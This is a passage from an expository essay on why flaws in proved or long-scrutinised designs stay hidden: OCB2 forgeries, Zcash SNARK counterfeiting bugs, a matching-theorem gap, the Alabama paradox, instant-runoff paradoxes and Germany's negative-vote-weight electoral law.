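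### A theorem used outside its conditions

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and lets the receiver reject any ciphertext that someone has altered or made up. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof that contained an error, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009.

OCB2 uses a block cipher, E, which scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a secret key. The same block always scrambles to the same result, so OCB2 mixes a secret mask into each block. The masks come from a secret value L that changes with every message. Block 1 gets the mask 2L, block 2 gets 4L, and each later mask is double the one before. (The arithmetic is a special kind in which addition is exclusive-or, so three times a mask is the mask ⊕ its double.)

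For every block except the last, OCB2 applies a mask both before and after encryption, so the ciphertext is E(text ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask. For the last block, it applies the mask only before encryption. It computes a pad, E(length ⊕ mask), where the length is the number of bits in that block, and combines the pad with the text. To produce the tag that the receiver will check, it combines all the blocks of text with three times the last mask and encrypts the result.

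Rogaway's proof had two parts. The first shows that the masked cipher behaves like an independent random scrambling for each mask, as long as any scheme using it follows certain restrictions. In particular, the scheme must not apply the same mask on both sides of the cipher in one place and on only one side in another. The second part shows that OCB2 is secure if its scramblings are random. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) points out that OCB2 does not always follow the restrictions, so the first part of the proof does not support the second.

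Encryption alone does not reveal the problem, because each block within a message has its own mask and position. The conflict arises when the receiver decrypts a message of a different length. Block 1 of a two-block message gets the mask 2L on both sides, but the only block of a one-block message gets it on one side because it is also the last block.

This is enough for a forgery that readers can check by hand. Suppose Alice encrypts a two-block message. The first block is n, the number 128 written as a block, and the second is a text M that the attacker knows. The attacker then sends the receiver a one-block message with Alice's nonce, which keeps L the same.

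| Item | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Alice's first ciphertext block, C1 | E(n ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L |
| Alice's second ciphertext block, C2 | M ⊕ E(n ⊕ 4L) |
| The attacker's forged block | C1 ⊕ n |
| The attacker's forged tag | C2 ⊕ M, which equals E(n ⊕ 4L) |
| The receiver's pad | E(n ⊕ 2L), which equals C1 ⊕ 2L |
| The text the receiver recovers | n ⊕ 2L |
| The tag the receiver expects | E(n ⊕ 2L ⊕ 2L ⊕ 4L), which equals E(n ⊕ 4L) |

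The tags match, so the receiver accepts a message that Alice never wrote. The attacker doesn't need to know L or the key.

Inoue and Minematsu (2018) published forgeries of this kind in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, almost fourteen years after the design appeared. Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying", though he thought Rogaway's later version, OCB3, seemed safe. Inoue and Minematsu wrote that their attacks did not break OCB2's privacy, but Bertram Poettering broke it about two weeks later by finding a way to distinguish OCB2's output from random data. By 16 November, Iwata (2018) had shown how to recover encrypted text in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*.

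### The elements nobody needed

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. It relies on zk-SNARKs, short strings of data with which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. Each payment carries a SNARK showing that the payer is spending real coins. Anyone who could make a SNARK for a false statement could create coins from nothing. (People usually call these strings proofs too, but "security proof" here always means a mathematician's argument that the system works.)

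Bryan Parno and three colleagues published a SNARK system called Pinocchio in 2013, with a security proof. Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza then modified it to reduce the verifier's work, and Zcash adopted their version. Parno's *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* (2015) pointed out that later papers often cited a peer-reviewed article that did not contain the modified protocol. The modified protocol appeared only in a 2014 technical report, which justified the change with an unproved lemma that is false.

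A verifier has to check that the prover used the numbers given in the statement. Pinocchio's verifier checks this in three places, and the modified verifier in only one. In that one place, the verifier adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its own polynomial, and the lemma required only that these polynomials be non-zero and all different. Parno took a small computation that multiplies input 1 by input 2 and by input 3, then multiplies the two results. Inputs 2 and 3 entered the verifier's sum only as 3 × input 2 + 4 × input 3.

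| Inputs | True output | Claimed output | 3 × input 2 + 4 × input 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 10 | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| 1, 10, 4 | 40 | 20 | 46 |

The verifier's sum is 46 in both cases, so a SNARK for the true claim also passes for the false one. Parno confirmed that libsnark, the software of Ben-Sasson and his colleagues, accepted the false claim. He had to switch off a speed optimisation for this example, but another false claim passed with the optimisation on. The polynomials must be independent so that a change in one input can never cancel a change in another.

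The flaw Ariel Gabizon found is in a different part of the same protocol. The verifier computes a public part from the statement, adds a private part that the prover supplies, and checks the total. Suppose a true statement has a public part of 46 and a private part of 10. A cheater could pass off a false statement with a public part of 50 by supplying a private part of 6, because the total would still be 56.

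To prevent this, the protocol makes the prover supply the private part twice, once plain and once multiplied by a secret number, α. The people who set up the system publish α-multiples of the private building blocks and then destroy α. A prover can combine these multiples but cannot make new ones. The cheater's adjustment of −4 consists of *public* building blocks, and Pinocchio's setup includes no α-multiples of those. The modified version's setup did include them, although an honest prover doesn't need them. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) shows that with these elements, anyone with a valid SNARK for one public input can make a SNARK for any other. A step-by-step derivation in Vac's *The infinite inflation glitch* confirms that the forgery always passes.

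To protect its secrets, the Zcash team removed the wireless chips from new computers before the set-up and destroyed the machines afterwards, according to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019). But the elements that made counterfeiting possible were in the material the team meant to publish.

Gabizon worked for the company behind Zcash. He noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018 while tidying up a presentation for the next day, as Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*, reports. Four insiders kept it secret. They slipped a repair into a planned upgrade in October and told the public in February 2019. The latency is therefore about four and a half years, and unusually the repair came before the public demonstration. (Zcash had another counterfeiting flaw in 2026, in its newer Orchard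 system, which Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, covers.)

Parno came close to finding this flaw in 2015. His note prints Pinocchio and the modified protocol side by side with the changes highlighted, and the extra α-multiples appear in the right-hand column. He discussed the changes to the published elements in terms of memory and computing time, and his own attack did not use them. His attack leaves the prover's private part alone and looks for two statements with the same public part, while Gabizon's changes the private part to make up for a different public part. Parno already had a complete explanation for why the protocol failed, with a working example, so he had little reason to look for an unrelated one.

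Parno offered two remedies, and the choice between them mattered more. One was to go back to Pinocchio, which would also have removed the extra elements. Ben-Sasson and his colleagues chose the other, which kept the faster verifier and added equations to make the polynomials independent, but left the extra elements in place. *A Bug in libsnark* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015) described the problem as a bug in one conversion step and reported that the fix increased the number of constraints by at most 0.007%. The fix corrected the fault that Parno had reported, but describing that fault as a bug in a conversion step made it seem unnecessary to re-examine the whole protocol, which still had no full security proof.

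Gabizon eventually wrote such a proof. It requires an algebraic condition on the polynomials and the removal of the redundant elements, so it covers both weak points. Anyone who had attempted a full proof in 2015 would have had to show that a cheater cannot make the α-multiple of an adjusted private part, and would probably have noticed that the set-up provided it.

Testing the software would not necessarily have revealed these flaws. Vac notes that some implementations left out the unused elements to save storage, which accidentally made them safe, and Hackett reports that some projects based on libsnark were unaffected. Similarly, a reply beneath Green's post says that Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows refused to install the same Wi-Fi key twice.

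### A condition missing from a matching theorem

John William Hatfield and Paul Milgrom's *Matching with Contracts* (2005), one of the best-known economics papers on matching, describes doctors and hospitals who sign contracts, each of which names a doctor, a hospital and terms such as pay. An outcome is stable if nobody wants to drop a contract, and no hospital and group of doctors would all rather sign different contracts with one another. The paper's main result is that a stable outcome always exists if contracts are substitutes for each hospital, meaning that the hospital would still reject any offer it rejects now if more offers were added to the list.

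*Matching with Contracts* (2005) also made a converse claim, that if one hospital violates the substitutes condition, there are preferences for everyone else that leave no stable outcome. Hatfield and Kojima (2008) refuted this and gave a weaker condition that is necessary. The proof error was not a serious flaw. It only made the theory look narrower than it is, so it did no harm to doctors or hospitals.

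More seriously, Aygun and Sönmez (2012) found in *Matching with Contracts* that the main result needs another condition, the irrelevance of rejected contracts, which Hatfield and Milgrom had used throughout without stating it. Under this condition, removing an offer the hospital would have rejected anyway does not change which offers it accepts. In symbols, if C(Y) is the set of offers the hospital accepts from a list Y, then C(Y ∪ {z}) = C(Y) whenever z is not in C(Y ∪ {z}).

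An invented hospital shows what happens without it. The hospital has one post, three doctors want it, and a hiring committee that can't agree on a ranking makes these choices:

| Applicants | Whom the committee hires |
| --- | --- |
| Any one doctor alone | That doctor |
| Dora and Emil | Emil |
| Emil and Fay | Fay |
| Fay and Dora | Dora |
| All three | Nobody, because the committee deadlocks |

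The committee satisfies the substitutes condition, because it never hires a doctor it rejected from a shorter list when more doctors are added. But it violates the irrelevance of rejected contracts, because it rejects Dora when all three doctors are on the list, yet switches to Fay if Dora withdraws.

No outcome is stable. If Emil has the post, the hospital and Fay would both rather sign with each other. Dora can displace Fay in the same way, and Emil can displace Dora. If the post is empty, the hospital and any one doctor would agree to fill it, and if two doctors hold it, the committee would drop one of them. So without the extra condition, the theorem is false when read as a statement about hospitals' choices.

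A hospital that ranked every possible set of contracts and always took the best one available could not behave like this. If its best choice from the long list does not include Dora, that choice is still available, and still the best, after she withdraws. The condition then holds without being stated. Aygun and Sönmez traced the problem to an ambiguity about whether the model starts from a ranking or from a rule for choosing. They preferred the second reading, under which several of the results fail without the condition, because they thought the first narrows the theory for no clear benefit. Their 2013 paper, *Matching with Contracts*, repeated the finding in the *American Economic Review*, eight years after the same journal published the original.

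As with Zcash, one group of critics found an error but missed another, which somebody else found later. Hatfield and Kojima stated the claim they refuted in terms of hospitals' *preferences*. The missing condition holds automatically when a hospital chooses from a ranking, which is presumably why they had no occasion to notice its absence.

### Whether a proof delays discovery

The cases differ in where the gap lay and in how long it took to show.

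| Proposal | Proof gap | Published | Flaw or error made public | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursive authentication | An ideal part replaced a real one | 1997 | 1997 | Under a year |
| Wi-Fi handshake | Nothing covered the join between two proved parts | 2004 | 2017 | 13 years |
| OCB2 | The design broke the conditions of a theorem it relied on | 2004 | 2018 | 14 years |
| Zcash's SNARK, dependent polynomials | A false lemma had no proof | 2014 | 2015 | About a year |
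| Zcash's SNARK, redundant elements | The modified protocol had no full proof | 2014 | 2019 | 4 to 5 years |
| Matching, converse claim | The claim was false | 2005 | 2008 | 3 years |
| Matching, main theorem | Nobody stated an assumption | 2005 | 2012 | 7 years |

Flaws stayed hidden longest in two standards with published security proofs, as one would expect if proofs discourage people from looking. Inoue and Minematsu wrote that people widely believed OCB2 was secure "thanks to the provable security proofs". Vanhoef and Piessens had the same worry about Wi-Fi. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that sells formal verification, lists complacency among the concerns they raised.

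Another explanation for the long delays is that writing a proof tends to remove the easier flaws before anyone else sees them. Paulson found the swapped certificates this way, and Galois mentions that Changhua He and John Mitchell found a problem in an early version of WPA2, which led to a better specification. The flaws that remain are harder to find, so they would take longer to surface even if the proof reassured no one. The Wi-Fi standard was also long and expensive to obtain, which would have slowed critics with or without a proof.

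Zcash's SNARK gives some idea of how long flaws can last when there is no full proof. The false lemma lasted about a year. Parno had helped design the protocol that the lemma modified, and an unproved lemma is an obvious place for such a reader to start. But the redundant elements lasted more than four years. The Zcash company wrote that expert cryptographers had missed them all that time, according to MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company's covert bug fix has confusing legal implications*. Working software and many citations can apparently reassure people as well as a proof can.

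Galois argues that a proof should discourage some searching for flaws, because it shows the next critic which areas are already clear. It compares this to smoothing bubbles out of an adhesive sheet, where a team makes faster progress if each member can say exactly which part is done. Ryan and Schneider worked this way. They knew of Paulson's proof and attacked a part of Bull's protocol that it left out. Paulson had made that easy by listing the differences between his version and Bull's, including the exclusive-or step, and by warning that one must never assume a "verified" protocol is infallible.

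The proofs for the other designs gave critics less help in finding the flaws. OCB2 broke a published restriction on one of its building blocks, but a reader had to check decryption as well as encryption to notice. The proofs for Wi-Fi's encryption method required that packet numbers not repeat, but the handshake, a separate part of the protocol, could make them repeat. Hatfield and Milgrom did not state the condition their proof needed. These are only a handful of well-known cases, but they suggest that a proof speeds up the discovery of flaws when its authors state plainly what they left out, and slows it down when readers remember only that the design was proved secure.

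Researchers have reasons not to say plainly what they proved. Galois admits that people who verify systems are tempted to say they "proved this protocol secure" because they fear the exact theorem will bore everyone else. Paulson adds that the field prizes proofs so highly that researchers have an incentive to publish security proofs for broken protocols.

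## Voting and seat-allocation rules whose paradoxes need unusual results to show

Some election rules have stayed in use for decades with a flaw that can make a party lose seats, or a candidate lose the election, by gaining votes. These flaws lasted despite a kind of scrutiny that protocols and encryption standards rarely get. Parliaments debate election rules, officials apply them in the open, and every losing party has a reason to look for faults. Few of the rules come with a proof that might discourage critics.

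### Alabama's eighth seat

A state's fair share of seats in a parliament is its fraction of the population multiplied by the number of seats, which is almost never a whole number. In 1792 Alexander Hamilton favoured a simple way of rounding these shares, now known as the largest-remainder method. Every state gets the whole-number part of its share, and any seats left over go, one each, to the states with the largest fractional parts. The American version also guaranteed every state at least one seat. President Washington vetoed Hamilton's bill, and the method did not become law until 1852.

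Suppose three states have 6, 6 and 2 million people.

| State | Population | Fair share of 10 seats | Seats | Fair share of 11 seats | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 million | 4.286 | 4 | 4.714 | 5 |
| B | 6 million | 4.286 | 4 | 4.714 | 5 |
| C | 2 million | 1.429 | 2 | 1.571 | 1 |

With ten seats, the whole-number parts of the fair shares account for nine, and state C gets the last one because it has the largest fraction. An eleventh seat raises every fair share by 10%, which adds 0.43 of a seat to each of the large states, A and B, but only 0.14 to C. The whole numbers still account for nine seats, but A and B now have larger fractions than C, so they get the two remaining seats and C loses one even though parliament has grown.

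After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the US Census Office, calculated how many seats each state would get for every size of the House of Representatives from 275 to 350. Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300.

| State | Fair share of 299 | Seats | Fair share of 300 | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | 18.640 | 18 | 18.702 | 19 |
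| Texas | 9.640 | 9 | 9.672 | 10 |
| Alabama | 7.646 | 8 | 7.671 | 7 |

Texas beat Alabama to the last seat by less than a thousandth of a seat. Seaton discovered the flaw, now called the Alabama paradox, 28 years after the method became law and almost ninety years after Hamilton proposed it. A single calculation for a House of fixed size cannot reveal it, because all the numbers look reasonable. Seaton found it because he could compare 76 calculations for different House sizes.

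After the 1900 census, Colorado was due three seats in a House of any size from 350 to 400 except 357, where it was due two. Virginia lost a seat to Maine although Virginia's population was growing faster. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, Congress added five seats to the House for Oklahoma so that no other state would be affected, but recalculating the allocation moved a seat from New York to Maine.

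### Losing by gaining votes

Instant-runoff voting uses ranked ballots to elect one person. Officials count the first choices. If nobody has a majority, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer each of those ballots to its next choice. They repeat this until someone has a majority.

In one example, 100 voters rank three candidates. At first, 39 voters rank them A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 26 rank them C, A, B. Then ten of the B supporters switch to A, B, C. Finally, 25 of the 49 voters who now hold that ranking stay home.

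| | Original ballots | Ten voters move A to the top | 25 of A's voters then stay home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choices | A 39, B 35, C 26 | A 49, B 25, C 26 | A 24, B 25, C 26 |
| Eliminated | C | B | A |
| Final count | A 65, B 35 | C 51, A 49 | B 49, C 26 |
| Winner | A | C | B |

In the second column, A loses *because* ten more people put A first, an effect called non-monotonicity. Their switch takes votes from B, so B is eliminated instead of C, and A faces a stronger opponent in the final. The third column shows the no-show paradox. If 25 of A's supporters stay at home, their second choice, B, wins instead of their last choice, C.

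The paradox appears only when the vote counts fall within narrow limits. If nine voters had switched to A instead of ten, B and C would have tied for last place. With eleven, A and C would have tied in the final, and with twelve or more, A would have won. An observer who tried a few random changes to the ballots would probably have found nothing wrong.

Thomas Hare proposed the single transferable vote, which fills several seats, in the 1850s, and the American architect William Robert Ware adapted it around 1870 into instant-runoff voting, which elects a single winner. The papers usually credited with stating the paradoxes came a century later. John H. Smith proved in 1973 that a family of runoff rules is non-monotonic, Gideon Doron and Richard Kronick gave a worked example for the single transferable vote in 1977, and Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams named the no-show paradox in 1983. Non-monotonicity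 in instant-runoff voting therefore stayed hidden for at most a little over 100 years, and the no-show paradox for at most a little over 110.

Studies of real ballots suggest that the paradoxes are uncommon. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) lists four earlier estimates for the single transferable vote, all made without complete ballot data: zero, 0.028%, 1.4% and 1.5% of elections. An analysis of real ballots from 135 instant-runoff elections found no case of the no-show paradox. The Scottish study added considerably to the number of documented anomalies. According to the study, so few had been documented before because nobody had searched a large set of multi-seat elections with full rankings available.

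The no-show paradox occurs in practice. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, Nick Begich was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. If enough of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

Preferences like those in the worked example are rare in public elections. In that example, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every rival head to head. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections in its data. Only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free voting website had one. These figures are indirect evidence about the paradoxes, which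 can also arise when there is a Condorcet winner, such as Begich.

### How a German party could gain a seat by losing votes

The German case is better documented, and the failure was not rare. Lübbert's *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts* (2009) explains the mechanism to members of the Bundestag, the national parliament. Each voter had two votes. The first helped choose a representative for one of 299 constituencies. The second went to a party, and second votes were supposed to decide how many of the 598 regular seats each party held.

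The calculation had three steps:

1. Officials shared out the 598 seats among the parties according to their second votes nationwide.
2. They divided each party's total among its lists in the sixteen states, according to where its second votes came from.
3. They subtracted the constituencies the party had won in each state from its share there and filled the rest from the state list.

When a party won more constituencies in a state than its share of seats, it kept the extra ones as surplus (or "overhang") seats, and the Bundestag grew. The other parties got no extra seats to compensate.

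These steps can go wrong together. A hypothetical party has earned ten seats nationwide and has lists in two states, East and West. It wins five constituencies in East and two in West. Now suppose it had received 20,000 fewer second votes in East, a loss too small to change its national total.

| | 460,000 votes in East | 440,000 votes in East |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes in West | 540,000 | 540,000 |
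| East's share of the ten seats | 4.60, rounded to 5 | 4.49, rounded to 4 |
| West's share of the ten seats | 5.40, rounded to 5 | 5.51, rounded to 6 |
| Constituencies won in East | 5 | 5 |
| Seats the party holds in East | 5 | 5, one of them surplus |
| Seats the party holds in West | 5 | 6 |
| Party's total | 10 | 11 |

The lost votes move a regular seat from East to West, but East's total doesn't fall, because its five constituency winners keep their seats anyway. Reading the table from right to left shows the party losing a seat because 20,000 more people voted for it. Germans call this *negatives Stimmgewicht*, or negative voting weight.

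The effect requires both surplus seats and linked state lists. Without surplus seats, East would lose what West gained, and the seat can move between the states only because linking puts their lists in a common pool. Parliament had allowed the linking and introduced the two-stage calculation in time for the 1957 election.

### What the experts knew

Oelbermann, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2010), in *Eine schonende Verbindung von Personen- und Verhältniswahl zum Abbau negativer Stimmgewichte*, credit the constitutional lawyer Hans Meyer with first raising the problem of negative vote weight, in a 1994 article on that year's election. Pappi and Herrmann (2010), in *Überhangmandate ohne negatives Stimmgewicht*, quote Meyer's observation that if the Christian Democrats (CDU) had received 4,000 fewer votes in Thuringia, one of their seats would have moved to Hesse. The electoral law dates from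 1956, so the latency is 38 years.

The flaw had been in the law since 1956, but surplus seats were less common before reunification in 1990, so it had fewer chances to cause harm. This partly explains the delay. After reunification, almost every election produced about a dozen surplus seats. The CDU won a record twelve in 1994, which led lawyers to re-examine the rules.

Ignorance among specialists cannot explain why the flaw survived after 1994. The Federal Constitutional Court mentioned the effect in 1997, when it considered a challenge to surplus seats. According to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008), the mention was brief and the challenge failed because the judges split four to four. Martin Fehndrich wrote about the electoral system's paradoxes for a popular science magazine in 1999. By 2000, Friedrich Pukelsheim, a mathematician at Augsburg, was calling the effect a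 fatal defect. According to Lübbert, experts had detected it after many earlier elections and had criticised it repeatedly.

AICGS's *Electoral Law Blues* (2012) says instead that critics could not prove until 2005 that such a thing could happen. Meyer's arithmetic had already proved it, but the paper may well be right about what it took to persuade people, because Meyer's example was a hypothetical election in which 4,000 voters in Thuringia abstained.

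### The late vote in Dresden

Eleven days before the election of 18 September 2005, a candidate for the far-right NPD in one of Dresden's constituencies died. Voting there was delayed by two weeks, and by then the results from the rest of the country were public. Unusually, anyone could calculate in advance how a given number of votes there would affect the outcome.

Fehndrich did so on the website Wahlrecht.de within days. He worked out that if the CDU won about 42,000 second votes in the constituency, it would lose a list seat in North Rhine-Westphalia, at the other end of the country. The CDU had won about 50,000 there in 2002. Its supporters were therefore told to give their first vote to the CDU's candidate and their second to another party.

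The CDU's candidate won the constituency with 57,931 first votes, while the party received only 38,208 second votes. The gap of nearly 20,000 is what one would expect if many people had followed the advice. Der Spiegel calculated that another 3,387 second votes would have wiped out the party's gain.

Wilko Zicht, a mobile-phone engineer who studied electoral law as a hobby, took the matter to the Constitutional Court with a fellow campaigner and Meyer's support. On 3 July 2008 the court ruled that the effect violated the equality and directness of elections. The court's press release (2008) gives a second example from the same election that did not depend on a late vote. If the Social Democrats (SPD) had received roughly 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg, they could have claimed one more seat in the Bundestag.

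The judges also found that the problem was "not a very rare exception" and that it generally affected the result whenever surplus seats arose. They let the 2005 election stand, partly because the error affected only a few seats and came from a paradox that was hard to understand. They gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law.

### A repair that kept the flaw

The Greens proposed a new method before the next election, but the Bundestag rejected it by 493 votes to 97 on 3 July 2009, exactly a year after the judgment. Germans voted that September under rules the court had declared unconstitutional, and the election produced 24 surplus seats.

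In 2011 the governing coalition of the CDU, CSU and FDP proposed its own bill, which reversed the order of the calculation. Each state would first receive seats according to how many people voted there, and the parties would then divide the seats within each state. Small parties might waste many votes in small states, so the bill pooled leftover votes nationally and awarded some extra seats for them.

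The Interior Ministry used simulations to test this bill, the SPD's rival bill and the old law. It generated 1,000 random elections resembling the 2005 election and 1,000 resembling the 2009 election. In each, it raised and lowered one party's second votes in one state by up to 20%, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the party's national seat total moved in the opposite direction to its votes. Five parties, sixteen states and two directions gave at most 160 cases per election. Von Knobloch sent the results to a senior CDU member of parliament on 2 September in *Wahlrechtsreform zur Beseitigung des sog. negativen Stimmgewichts* (2011).

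| Rules | Elections like 2005 with the effect | Elections like 2009 with the effect | Average cases per election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old law | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 9.73 and 8.80 |
| SPD bill | 791 of 1,000 | 612 of 1,000 | 7.23 and 5.76 |
| Coalition bill | 982 of 1,000 | 915 of 1,000 | 3.83 and 3.81 |

The old law failed at least once in every simulated election. The coalition's bill more than halved the number of failures, but over 90% of simulated elections still had at least one.

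One of the ministry's examples uses the actual votes from 2009. Under the bill, the CDU would have earned two extra seats for leftover votes, assigned to its state lists with the most leftover votes. One would have gone to Schleswig-Holstein, where the party had 27,837 leftover votes, just ahead of Saxony-Anhalt with 26,841. With 1,462 fewer CDU votes in Schleswig-Holstein, that seat would have gone to Saxony-Anhalt instead. The party would still have kept all nine of its seats in Schleswig-Holstein because it won nine constituencies there, so its national total would have risen from 194 to 195, through the same mechanism as under the earlier rules.

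The Bundestag passed the coalition's law on 29 September, three months after the court's deadline. Two weeks later campaigners at Wahlrecht.de published *Beispiele für negatives Stimmgewicht nach dem neuen Wahlgesetz* (2011), which applied the new rules to Dresden. If 5,000 CDU voters there had stayed at home in 2005, Saxony would have had 33 seats instead of 34, and Berlin 24 instead of 23. The CDU would have lost no seats in Saxony, because of its constituency winners, and would have gained one in Berlin. Fewer votes could therefore still give a party more seats, which was the Dresden problem the law was written to cure.

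Their other example does not depend on surplus seats. If 40,000 supporters of the Left party in Berlin had not voted in 2009, a seat would have moved from Berlin to North Rhine-Westphalia, where the Left would have won it. In Berlin, the Greens would at first have lost a seat, then regained it through their leftover votes. The Left would have had 78 seats instead of 77.

The ministry's simulations could not have found either case. The ministry varied a party's second votes but kept the number of people voting fixed, as if the missing supporters had voted but left the second vote blank. The campaigners asked what happens when supporters stay at home, which under the new law changes how many seats a state has. This is the same difference as between non-monotonicity and the no-show paradox, and a rule can pass a test for one while failing a test for the other.

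In Meyer (2012), *Normenkontrollklage*, the lawyer who had started the discussion asked the court, on behalf of 214 members of the Bundestag, to strike down the new law. The court did so on 25 July 2012, partly because the link between turnout and state seats still allowed negative voting weight. JURIST's *Germany Constitutional Court rules national election law unconstitutional* (2012) reports that the court also found that surplus seats gave the larger parties an unfair benefit.

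A 2013 law based the states' seats on population instead of turnout and gave the other parties extra seats to balance the surplus ones. A 2023 Act abolished surplus seats. A constituency winner now enters parliament only if the party's second votes cover the seat, a rule the court upheld in *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024). The repair came 19 or 29 years after Meyer's article, depending on which law counts as the repair.

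### Why knowing was not enough

The people who could change the rule usually gained from it. From 1949 to 1998, German elections produced 52 surplus seats, and 45 of them went to the side that formed the government. In 1994, surplus seats raised Helmut Kohl's majority from one to five, according to Der Spiegel. Gerhard Schröder of the SPD challenged surplus seats in court after that election, but several such seats helped him become chancellor in 1998, and his government left the rule in place.

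There was also no attacker to force a quick fix. Pappi and Herrmann point out that in an ordinary election, a party cannot know the other results precisely enough to tell its supporters where to abstain. A bank has to act within days when its customers lose money to a forged card, but a voter whose ballot loses her party a seat has no way to notice, and neither does the candidate who would have won it.

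Yet self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the alternatives also had drawbacks. Pappi and Herrmann applied the Greens' method to the 2009 results. It subtracts constituency winners before dividing a party's remaining seats among the states, so states without a surplus lose seats to offset the surplus elsewhere. The CDU in North Rhine-Westphalia would have fallen from 45 seats to 37, and the party's 80,565 voters in Bremen would have had no CDU member. Pappi and Herrmann preferred to treat each state as a separate election, which keeps surplus seats and removes the link between lists. Oelbermann and colleagues objected that about a fifth of all second votes in 2009 would then have had no effect, because they went to parties whose constituency winners already exceeded their share of seats.

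### A property without a name, a failure without a trace

The German constitution requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret. A lawyer checking the 1956 law against that list would have found no explicit rule against a party losing seats by gaining votes, and the court later had to derive one from equality and directness. Voting theorists had been writing about monotonicity since the 1970s, but German writers on electoral law had no settled term for the flaw. Pukelsheim called it a reversal of voting weight and others an inverse success value, while AICGS dates the expression "negative vote" to the aftermath of Dresden. The political scientist Behnke (2010) still thought the common names misleading.

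Naming a flaw makes it easier to find, because people know what to check for in each new rule and can divide the work. Once the court had defined the effect, a ministry could test three sets of rules on thousands of elections within weeks. But the ministry's findings were limited because the court's definition did not cover people staying at home.

The lack of a name is still the weaker explanation for why these flaws stayed hidden. Seaton had no word for what he saw in his table, and Meyer needed only arithmetic. Both worked out a result that had not happened. Such failures do not show in the actual result, because the officials have followed the law correctly and the numbers add up. Even a machine-checked vote count would have confirmed the seats in Hamburg. To find the flaw, someone has to take the real votes, change them slightly and run the whole calculation again.

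That used to be laborious, and for ranked ballots it was often impossible, because officials published totals and not the individual rankings. Dresden was exceptional because it voted late, when everyone could see the results of a real election with only one number missing. Lübbert compares this to observing the effect under laboratory conditions. The ministry's simulations later confirmed that the failing case itself was ordinary.

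### Paradoxes people may have to accept

Defenders of a rule with a paradox often reply that every rule has one. For allocating seats, this is nearly a theorem. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved in 1982 that with four or more states, no method can meet two reasonable requirements: giving every state its fair share rounded up or down, and never moving a seat from a growing state to a shrinking one.

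Divisor methods do not guarantee that each state gets its fair share rounded up or down. Officials divide every state's population by the same number, round the results, and adjust the number until the seats add up. To add a seat, they lower the divisor, which raises every state's result, so no state can lose a seat and the Alabama paradox is impossible. But suppose a 100-seat parliament represents one state with 904,000 people and six states with 16,000 each. The fair shares are 90.4 seats for the large state and 1.6 for each small one. A divisor of 10,300 gives the large state 87.8, rounded to 88, and each small state 1.55, rounded to 2, for a total of 100. The large state is more than two seats short of its fair share. Congress has accepted this kind of error since 1941, when it adopted a divisor method with slightly different rounding.

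Ranked ballots also force a choice between flaws. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must sometimes reward people for staying at home. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compared instant-runoff voting with five points-based rules on 421 American elections. The points-based rules never suffer from monotonicity paradoxes, but they rewarded voters more often than instant-runoff voting did for leaving candidates off the ballot or for ranking a compromise candidate above their true preference. A city that knows about these trade-offs could reasonably still choose instant-runoff voting.

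The defence fails for some paradoxes because they are avoidable. The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that negative voting weight was not a necessary result of combining local representatives with proportional representation, so parliament could keep both and remove the effect.

Some scholars thought the judges asked too much. *Germany's Mixed-Member Electoral System* (2012) blames both parliament and the court for taking equality of outcome to an extreme. Oelbermann and colleagues argued that the 2008 judgment need not be read as requiring a rule that makes the effect impossible even in theory. If parliament had to exclude every possible case, they wrote, it would have little freedom to pursue other goals, such as fair representation of the states. They proposed a method that would make the effect very rare in practice. This is a reasonable position for a case that needs very unusual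 numbers, like the switch of exactly ten voters from B to A. The 2011 law would not have met even this looser standard, because it failed in more than nine out of ten simulated elections.

A flaw also has to be known before anyone can accept it. Nobody had accepted non-monotonicity in 1900, because nobody had shown that instant-runoff voting was non-monotonic. People choosing a rule may not consider even a published paradox. From the 1987 election onwards, the Bundestag allocated its seats by the largest-remainder method (called Hare/Niemeyer), more than a century after Seaton's table showed that this method can produce the Alabama paradox. It switched to a divisor method in March 2008, which ended the Alabama paradox but not negative voting weight.

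## Auction and matching rules that participants learned to exploit

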